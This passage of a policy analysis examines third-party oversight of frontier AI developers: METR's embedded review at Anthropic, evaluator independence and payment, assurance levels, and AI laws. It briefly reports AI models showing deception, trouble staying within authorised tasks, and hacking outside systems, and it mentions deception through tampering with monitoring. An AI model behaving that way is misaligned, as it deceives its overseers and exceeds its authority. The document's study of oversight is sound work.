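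METR had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had used its redaction right and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. It used this to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see where the argument relies on evidence they can't check, which isn't possible with an ordinary system card. But they still can't judge whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, and its own staff disagreed about the result after seeing everything.

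Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A description of exactly how AI speeds up research would be valuable to competitors, and if they copied it, the whole industry might speed up just when Amodei wants it to slow down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", according to Brinsa.

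Earlier redactions were much lighter. In March, METR (2026) examined five redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR corrected two labels, but thought that disclosing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. METR also examined how companies use AI agents internally, in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

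In March, METR gave its own opinion of each redaction. This is more useful than only noting that something is missing, because a company that removes an embarrassing fact and calls it a trade secret can expect the evaluator to object. In November, the redactions were far larger. METR described what was missing, but readers had only the company's word that it had to be secret.

The change from March to November may reflect the subject more than Anthropic's attitude. Evidence about whether a model would sabotage its developer can often be published without helping a rival, but evidence about how quickly the company improves its models is close to instructions for improving them. If so, redactions will be heaviest on the question Amodei considers most urgent, whether AI is speeding up its own development beyond anyone's control.

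Ajeya Cotra objects to relying on this kind of private judgement at all, arguing that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature while there are no agreed methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant can check a company's books in private because everybody knows the rules the accountant applies. Researchers still have to work out the rules for AI, and to do that they need to see the evidence and argue about it. The disagreement within METR supports Cotra's argument. If experts with the same data can't agree on what it means, a wider debate would probably improve the answer.

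Openness has limits, since some evidence could help people misuse a model. Giving METR deep access also creates a security risk, because anyone who wants Anthropic's secrets can now attack METR too. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public AI models, and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either case.

### Is METR independent enough?

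Four days after Amodei proposed the arrangement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, and called Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors a malicious lie. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. METR also accepts free use of companies' models, though no cash. Its financial connections to Anthropic's investors raise the separate question of who should pay an evaluator.

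Social ties between inspectors and staff are a weakness. Beim's report suggests that examiners can become deferential through daily contact alone, and some of METR's people were friends with AI company staff before they started. The NRC moves its resident inspectors after seven years to prevent such closeness, but nobody has announced a similar limit for the six people at Anthropic.

So far, though, METR's published work doesn't read like that of a captured evaluator. METR has said publicly that Anthropic miscounted a survey, that the company's case against misalignment was far from adequate, and that its public report understated how fast its research was moving. METR made the last criticism while Anthropic was preparing for its initial public offering, when a friendly evaluator would have had good reason to be vague. Gyges wrote before any of the autumn reviews appeared.

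This evidence does not show, however, what would happen if METR thought a model was too dangerous to use and Anthropic disagreed. In May, October and November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models under review was low. The risk may have been low, but an evaluator that deferred to the company on this main question and was strict about everything else would have produced the same record.

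Gyges's second objection is that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to watch a company with thousands of employees and millions of users. But a bank supervisor can have many more employees to watch. If Anthropic had 5,000 employees, each of the six evaluators would be responsible for about 830 of them. JPMorgan Chase had more than 240,000 employees in 2014, so a team of 20 supervisors would have had at least 12,000 each. A team doesn't have to watch everyone if it can choose where to look. However, bank supervisors have a large agency behind them and decades of standard reports that let them spot an unusual figure quickly. METR's staff have to work out what to measure as they go, and six people can't do that for every model and every kind of risk.

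The hardest objection to answer is that the access is revocable, though Gyges lists it last and calls it perhaps the least of the objections. Anthropic can send METR's staff home if they become annoying, which a bank can't do with its examiners, and the staff know it. Ending the arrangement would embarrass Anthropic because it promised it so publicly, and this gives METR some protection while people are paying attention. METR has less protection against smaller changes that wouldn't make headlines, such as slower answers, a narrower definition of what the team needs to see, or heavier redactions. Only a law could take the choice away from the company, and Amodei himself has asked governments to require embedded evaluators at the other frontier developers.

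Gyges accuses METR of failing as an auditor and overseer, but METR had said long before that it never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Gyges also criticizes METR for staying silent about Amodei's comparison, which seems fair because the comparison greatly overstates METR's powers. METR's reviews have given the public information about Anthropic that it would not otherwise have had, but METR cannot demand more documents from the company or stop it from using a model that METR considers unsafe.

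## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

METR takes no fee from Anthropic, which makes it unusual among inspectors. Companies normally choose and pay the accountants who audit their books and the laboratories that certify their products. A client can replace an inspector who finds too many problems, so the inspector has a financial reason to find fewer.

Suppose an evaluator charges a developer $500,000 a year and expects to keep the contract for four more years. If a harsh report loses the client, the evaluator loses $2 million in revenue. If it writes a lenient report instead, a later disaster could expose the report and ruin the evaluator's reputation. But if exposure would cost $20 million and has a 5% chance of happening, the expected cost is only $1 million, so the evaluator is better off financially being lenient. A regulator can change this incentive by preventing the developer from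 dropping its evaluator, or by rechecking the evaluator's work so that a false report is more likely to be discovered.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, with AAA as the top grade. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the issuers instead. Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and needed AAA ratings to sell most of them. A bank could show its plans to several agencies, and an agency generally earned its full fee only if the bank used its rating. The agencies also advised banks on how to structure a security to get the desired grade, so they were grading products they had helped design.

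These ratings had legal consequences. Many funds could buy only highly rated bonds, and from 2001 American bank rules gave top-rated mortgage securities a risk weight of 20%, compared with 50% for most ordinary mortgages. A bank that swapped $100 billion of mortgages for AAA securities backed by similar mortgages cut its risk-weighted assets from $50 billion to $20 billion. The bank therefore had a reason to want the AAA rating even if it doubted the rating was accurate.

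Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the official American inquiry into the crisis. The agencies' models, like OFHEO's, also underestimated how far house prices could fall, so the downgrades alone don't prove that fees corrupted the ratings. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that test for the conflict of interest more directly. In one, the team that monitored an agency's existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with its customers. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

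Later reforms still let issuers choose their rating agency. New York's attorney general got the agencies to charge upfront, and the Dodd-Frank Act restricted the other services they could sell to companies they rated. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would have assigned an agency to each new security of this kind, but the final law required a study first, and the board was never created.

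### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested this kind of assignment in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly report from a certified auditor, who was supposed to visit three times and measure pollutants in the air and wastewater. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although an audit firm could work for the same plant for only three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

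The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half at random for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010. They assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

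Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to the recheck | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

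False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The improvement therefore didn't come from better auditors joining the new system.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, a 28% reduction according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the most extreme readings are capped.

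Nearly all of the fall in pollution came from the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues trace this to the regulator's penalties, since plants cleaned up when an honest report was likely to bring one. The regulator threatened a plant with closure or cut off its electricity in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% where it was more than ten times the limit.

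The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, the fixed fee from a central fund and the repeat checks, because all three began together at the same plants. There were too few plants to test each measure alone. The bonus for accuracy came a year later, and auditors reported sharply higher pollution when it started. This suggests the bonus had its own effect, though something else could have changed at the same time.

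Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would work well separately. An auditor who was paid more but faced no repeat checks could keep the extra money and still invent the readings. If plants chose their own auditors, they would still look for lenient ones, even with repeat checks. An AI scheme that borrowed only one of these parts could not count on the same result.

Gujarat's pollution regulator approved random assignment of auditors, a set fee and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the research. Software now assigns the auditors. Plants pay for their audits again, but at a fixed price, so they can't offer an auditor more for a favorable report.

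India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) wrote random assignment of auditors into national rules and left the fee to later guidelines. The rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company, among an auditor's tasks, which could bring back the conflict of interest that arises when companies choose their own auditors. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

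### Four arrangements for AI

The fees in the table are loose estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

| Arrangement | Cost | Expertise | Route to capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Government tester** | Taxpayers fund a permanent staff | Strong at AISI, but most governments struggle to hire specialists | Ministers who want a bigger AI industry can cut the budget, and staff may hope for jobs at developers |
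| **Private evaluator, with the developer choosing and paying** | $300,000 to $600,000 for a short review, $1 million or more for a longer one | The widest choice of specialists | The developer can hire someone more lenient |
| **Private evaluator, with a levy on developers paying** | The same fees, plus the cost of running the fund | The same specialists | The developer may still choose, and whoever controls the fund gains influence |
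| **Private evaluator, with a regulator assigning** | The same fees, plus staff to license, match and recheck evaluators | Only evaluators who qualify, and each must get to know an unfamiliar company | Developers can lobby over who qualifies |

Cost is unlikely to be the deciding factor. Anthropic has proposed regulating only companies that train large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If continuous oversight cost each of these companies $5 million a year, that would be less than 1% of its AI revenue or less than 0.5% of its AI research and development spending.

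Expertise is a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision because governments have trouble hiring specialists and keeping up with the technology. They also don't want one institution to hold too much power over AI. But AISI's Zero Energy range shows that a government can do this work if it is willing to pay for it. Private auditors have little money compared with developers, and may turn down the riskiest models for fear of a lawsuit.

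If a levy on developers pays for evaluations but developers still choose their evaluators, a lenient evaluator will get more work than a strict one. A levy also doesn't protect an inspector from politicians. Charges on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac paid for their regulator, OFHEO, but Congress still controlled its budget. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a better model. It recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and none of them can choose its inspectors.

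AI evaluators also depend on developers for access, which the Gujarat auditors needed much less. Any scheme that assigns evaluators would therefore have to give them a legal right to see models and records.

### Evaluator shopping

In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the evaluator that will ask the least of them and judge them most generously. It suggested that government agencies could rate evaluators on published criteria, such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. Anthropic also suggested licensing evaluators, disclosing their financial ties, requiring waiting periods before staff move between evaluators and developers, and funding evaluations through the government or a common industry fund.

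This comes close to the Gujarat system, but agencies "could" assign evaluators and would not have to. Each developer would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator within six months of the law taking effect, but could pick it. Ratings would help only if they detected leniency, which is hard to judge from public reasoning when much of the evidence is secret. For example, outsiders could not have graded METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's research speed.

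The repeat check from Gujarat would be a better basis for a rating. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar check, in which a second auditor with the same access redoes part of the first auditor's work. This should work well for a hacking test, where both auditors can count successes, but less well for judging whether a model might deceive its developer. Honest experts can read the same evidence differently, as METR's staff did, so a disagreement between two evaluators wouldn't prove that either had been lenient.

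Somebody also has to decide which evaluators are qualified. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* has governments and industry set the standards for evaluators together, which would let developers influence the rules for their own inspectors. Brundage and colleagues want a separate body to write the standards, inspect the auditors and withdraw accreditation when needed. Its board would include many people from outside both the AI and the auditing industries.

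### Assurance levels

A developer can also get an easy audit by keeping it short or narrow. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much to trust an audit's conclusion. The dates for the levels are their January 2026 estimates, and those for the two highest levels assume large investments.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor could still miss | Earliest date |
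|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Weeks to a few months, testing one system with some internal documents | Anything the company deliberately hides | Already possible |
| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months, with test logs, safety records and staff interviews | Secret training runs, and problems in areas nobody sampled | Early to mid-2026 |
| **AAL-3, high** | Years, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Early 2027 |
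| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous, with several teams, surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. The newer embedded arrangement is harder to classify because METR's access to internal systems goes well beyond AAL-1, but Anthropic can refuse its requests, which AAL-3 wouldn't allow.

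A level describes how sure the auditor can be, not how safe the company is. In an AAL-3 audit, the auditor could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are terrible. Companies may still be tempted to advertise their level as a safety grade.

The proposal requires money from someone other than the developer only at AAL-3 and above. But at AAL-1 auditors mostly take the company's word, so a lenient auditor can avoid finding problems by not asking about them. The audits in Gujarat were short and simple, and the conflict of interest still corrupted them. The best defence of the proposal is that, without a central fund, a ban on developer payment might leave many companies with no audit at all. Brundage and colleagues do call for urgent research on other ways to pay auditors, with progress by the end of 2026.

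Until then, they suggest limiting the share of an auditor's fees that comes from any one client. Other professions often set this limit at 10% or 15% a year. An auditor with six equally large clients gets about 17% from each, so a firm that worked only for the three to six American frontier developers would exceed either limit. It would need other customers, or the limit would have to be higher.

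### How many evaluators there are

Demand for evaluators may soon exceed supply. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Anthropic conceded in its June framework that there was not yet a mature field of independent evaluators. Good figures are lacking, and Brundage and colleagues want funders to pay for regular public counts. In December 2025 they found that only a select few evaluators got early or deeper access to models. Putting a team of six, about the size of METR's team at Anthropic, at each of six developers would take 36 people, roughly as many as METR employs in total.

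Taxpayers fund AISI, donors fund METR, and Irregular is a business whose customers include AI developers. More money would help evaluators hire, but many of the people who know frontier models best own shares in the companies that make them, and former employees may be unable to sell their shares while the company is private. Brundage and colleagues propose barring anyone with a direct stake in a developer from leading its audit, but letting them do narrow technical work on the audit if they disclose the stake. They also propose training university researchers, who have many of the necessary skills and could use the extra income.

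The shortage is a particular problem for random assignment. In its first year, the Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms available, and more of them wanted to take part than it could include. If only two or three evaluators can assess a frontier model properly, a developer will know who is likely to inspect it even when the assignment is random, and an agency will hesitate to suspend an evaluator for leniency because it would have nobody to send instead.

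## What a failed test triggers, and who can stop a model

Even a strict evaluator achieves little if nobody has to act on a bad result. In fields that have long used stress tests or inspections, the consequences range from smaller dividends to a dispute at the United Nations.

| Field | Trigger | Consequence | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Banks** | Capital falls below the bank's requirement | Limits on dividends, buybacks and bonuses | Nobody, because the limits apply automatically |
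| **Clinical trials** | Results still missing 30 days after a formal notice | Fines of up to $15,107 a day | The FDA, which lists no fines so far |
| **Nuclear plants** | The regulator judges a plant unsafe | An order to shut down | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| **Nuclear safeguards** | The IAEA's board finds a country in breach | Referral to the UN Security Council | The board, then the Council, where five countries have a veto |

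A regulator can hesitate when a shutdown depends on its decision. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant but never issued it. The commission had been willing to act in March 1987, when it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept in the control room.

A company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so the drug stays off the market while the regulator is undecided. A frontier model in the United States needs no such approval, and its developer can release it while officials are still deciding what to do.

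### What AI law requires now

The main laws on frontier models are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025 for duties, August 2, 2026 for enforcement |
| **Coverage** | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties for companies earning over $500 million a year | Much the same | All general-purpose models, with the fullest duties above 10²⁵ operations |
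| **Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | Two to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Power to stop a release** | None | None | The AI Office can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

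Under SB 53, a large developer has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and issue a report with each new model. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the company decides what to promise in it. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest fine is $1 million, or 0.002% of revenue, while the EU's largest fine would be $1.5 billion.

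In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that removed the ban and cut the fines.

The EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can demand documents, test a model itself and order changes. Developers can show that they comply with the law by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk would be unacceptable, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter a lot while evaluators are scarce. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed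 the code. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of how California is implementing SB 53, defends the law's light approach as a way to gather evidence. Rules made too early could entrench bad policy, and waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions and lets officials check what they say. According to the study, California still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports. It also needs to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

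SB 53 is meant to gather evidence, but its first year suggests that it may miss the most informative incidents, which would be a serious gap. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan points out in *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), a summary of her new bill, that it is unclear whether any incident that year met the threshold for reporting. One of the incidents was an attack on the company Hugging Face involving OpenAI's models. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a model that breaks into another company's computers may not qualify. Much of what the public knows about these incidents came from companies that chose to disclose them.

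Two more California laws, signed in September 2026, create a state registry of auditors and a framework for independent organisations that assess AI (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The registry doesn't have to be fully running until January 1, 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*). Illinois already requires an annual outside audit, but the audit mainly checks whether a developer follows its own safety guidelines and makes the disclosures the law requires.

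### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on promises. In August 2026 it reviewed a voluntary framework with leading developers under which they can submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*. On September 29, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

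1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

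Large banks organise their risk management similarly, but they also have a supervisor who can punish them. The Accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. A board that owes duties to the company's shareholders still makes the final decision, and nothing obliges it to delay a release while the company fixes a problem.

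The Accord also says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei, who signed the Accord, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. The Accord could still help a future regulator, because a company that already has an internal control team and an outside auditor would find it harder to argue that a law requiring them was impractical.

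### The model OpenAI held back

The day before the signing, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

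This is a real case of a failed test stopping a release, and it probably did OpenAI some harm, since a company gains little from announcing that its next product is untrustworthy. Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't come out in October, but they had to take the reason on trust because OpenAI had designed the tests, set the standard and judged the results. If OpenAI had registered a pass mark beforehand, outsiders could have checked how far the model fell short and whether its successor met the same mark.

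Shelving a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model in its own research. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use and send summaries to the state, but the public doesn't see those summaries.

According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If both reports are right, the company acted on one set of internal warnings and ignored another within a year. A regulator would have to make sure the response to such warnings depended less on who was making the decision.

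### Two bills and two blueprints

The four most detailed American proposals differ most in what would happen if an evaluator had not finished when a developer wanted to release its model.

| | Who tests | Who may block | If the tester is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Massachusetts Senate provision** | Third parties that the developer hires | Nobody | The developer may break the law's timetable, but can still release |
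| **California's ASSURE Act** | The developer, overseen by embedded evaluators whom the state assigns | The state's emergency office, during a critical incident | The sponsor's summary describes no hold on release |
| **Anthropic's June framework** | The developer, reviewed by at least one independent evaluator | The government, if the risk of catastrophe is significant | Release goes ahead unless the government intervenes |
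| **Amodei's November principles** | The developer, outside testers and embedded evaluators | The government, including during training | A waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days could run out first |

Massachusetts is the closest to acting. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would require an independent evaluation of a large developer's models at least once every 120 days and a yearly audit of whether the developer obeys the law. Evaluators would get unredacted documents and access to the company's most capable models. They would publish their own report within 30 days of delivering it to the developer, and say whether the company's redactions were appropriate. This would give evaluators a legal right to some of what METR negotiated with Anthropic.

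Evaluations would follow a fixed 120-day schedule, regardless of when models are released. A developer could release a model the day after one evaluation and wait almost 120 days for the next. The public might not see the report for another 30 days, about five months after the release, and by then the company might have replaced the model. According to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026), even if evaluators called a model dangerous, the state couldn't use their findings to halt its development.

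The provision may also lapse before becoming law. The Senate passed it in July as part of an economic development bill, but the House version contains nothing on frontier AI. Negotiators from both chambers had not agreed on a text by December 3, and unfinished bills lapse after the session ends on January 5, 2027, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*.

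Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act in California on December 7, 2026, so no committee has considered it yet. It would shorten the deadline for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are in imminent danger, and widen the definition of a critical incident to cover the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. Its strictest rules would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. SB 53 uses revenue instead, which can leave out a well-funded company that has a powerful model but few customers.

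The bill would also let California's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain a critical incident or disclose information about it. Officials could use this power to stop a model's training, according to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026). The power would be most useful once something had visibly gone wrong. If a model had failed a test but hadn't yet hurt anyone, officials' ability to act would depend on the definition of an incident.

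Anthropic's framework deals with that case more directly. The government could block a release because of the risk a model poses, without waiting for an incident, and could impose penalties tied to a company's global revenue that rise with repeated violations. Anthropic would apply the rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and suggests that policymakers could start with a lighter approach and strengthen it as evaluation matures. It also wants safeguards against officials misusing the power. These limits are sensible, but "significant risk of catastrophic harm" is much vaguer than a capital ratio, and a company facing a ban would have a strong reason to dispute it in court.

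In November Amodei outlined five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and powers to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. The speed limit includes the waiting period in the table, which would apply before a much stronger model could help build the next one. A fixed wait guarantees evaluators time to test and begins without a finding of danger. Legislators would still have to decide whether an unfinished test extends the wait. If it doesn't, a developer could answer evaluators' questions slowly until the wait ended.

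In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points, though he considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate.

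### How much delay

OpenAI objects that the Massachusetts evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks legislators fear. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to checking a car's brake lights and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart. The evaluations would take up staff time, but Massachusetts wouldn't require a developer to wait for one before releasing a model. The objection therefore applies better to proposals that include the power to block a release.

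Drug regulation shows that delay can be severe and that money can reduce it. Since 1992 the FDA has charged companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return it agrees to meet deadlines. These are now generally ten months for an ordinary application and six for an urgent one. Review times roughly halved over the 1990s. However, Daniel Carpenter, a co-author of Microsoft's case study of drug regulation, and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, reviewers who were running out of time approved some drugs that they should have examined for longer.

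The FDA also uses a different default for human trials, an earlier and smaller step than sale. A company must notify the agency before starting to test a drug on people, and can begin after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold. A late review therefore holds up sales to millions of patients but not a small trial. AI law could make the same distinction between a limited trial with selected customers and a worldwide release. The comparison works less well for internal use, which may look like a small step but could be the most dangerous one if the model is helping to build its successor.

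Nuclear licensing is the better warning about delay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took almost four years, from 2008 to 2012, to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. A frontier model would be obsolete long before such a review ended. Amodei's waiting period is far shorter, but it would also slow development. If a company needs 180 days to build each generation of models, adding a 90-day wait brings the total to 270 days and slows progress by a third. The slowdown is smaller if the company can prepare its data and chips during the wait. Amodei wants this slowdown, but it also delays any medical or scientific benefits.

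### Capture and the cost to small companies

Axios reported that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The phrase covers two worries. One is that companies will weaken the rules or win over the people who enforce them. The other is that large companies will welcome strict rules because small rivals can't afford to comply.

There is good evidence for the first worry. SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the tech industry, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework that leaves "severe risk" undefined and would have a government body develop the missing tests with the companies it measures. The pool of experts is also small. Three people who worked on the Carnegie study of SB 53 have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI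 and the California office that receives incident reports, respectively. The same people may well end up writing the rules, enforcing them and working for the companies that have to follow them, though this doesn't make the study wrong.

Anthropic has also influenced the debate. Several parts of the Massachusetts text, such as rating evaluators on the rigour of their published reasoning and paying them from a pooled fund, closely resemble Anthropic's June framework, and the company has called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". But Anthropic would have to obey the same rules, and a company that only wanted a friendly regulator would be unlikely to lobby for an evaluator with a right to its unredacted documents.

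Judging by the older regimes, weak regulators such as OFHEO are the easiest to capture, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had ample legal power at Davis-Besse and still gave way. A law can reduce the risk of a regulator giving way by making some consequences automatic, as the bank rules do. For example, it could bar a release if the developer had refused an evaluator access. Such a refusal is easier to establish than whether a model is dangerous.

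The second worry depends on the threshold. If independent oversight cost $5 million a year, a company spending $100 million on research, the minimum for the ASSURE Act's strictest rules, would pay 5% of its research budget. A company spending $10 billion would pay 0.05%. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers already complain about the voluntary federal framework, which the government worked out with the largest companies and has kept private. The FDA waives its fee for a small company's first drug application, and a fund for AI evaluations could offer a similar waiver. A full exemption would be riskier, since Silicon Valley Bank was exempt from the strictest bank rules when it collapsed.

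### Foreign competition

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the White House's 2025 AI plan described a race for "global dominance", mainly against China, that a hands-off policy was supposed to help America win. The argument is that if American companies have to wait for evaluators and Chinese ones don't, the most capable models will eventually be Chinese, and nobody in Washington will be able to test or stop them.

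The effect of a delay depends heavily on the size of the American lead. AISI's estimate that open models, the best of which are Chinese, trail closed ones by seven months gives a rough measure of it. One 90-day wait would use up less than half of that lead, but three would eliminate it if the followers kept up their own pace. They might slow down too, because they learn partly from the leaders' published work and the outputs of their released models. In Mowshowitz's account, Amodei argues that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down, such as tighter controls on chips. That argument supports a short delay much better than an open-ended one.

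A country can also apply its rules to foreign products. An overseas drug company has to satisfy the FDA before it can sell to Americans, and the EU AI Act covers any developer that offers a model in Europe. This stops foreign companies from undercutting domestic ones at home, but it does nothing about models that a foreign government uses for its own purposes or that anyone can download.

Bank regulators faced a similar complaint in the 1980s, when American banks objected that Japanese rivals could operate with less capital. The central banks of the main financial powers, including Japan, responded with the Basel Accord of 1988, which set a common minimum for capital. Foreign banks needed permission from local regulators to do business in New York or London, which gave the central banks an advantage that AI negotiators lack. China's AI companies depend less on access to American customers,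 although they still want American chips.
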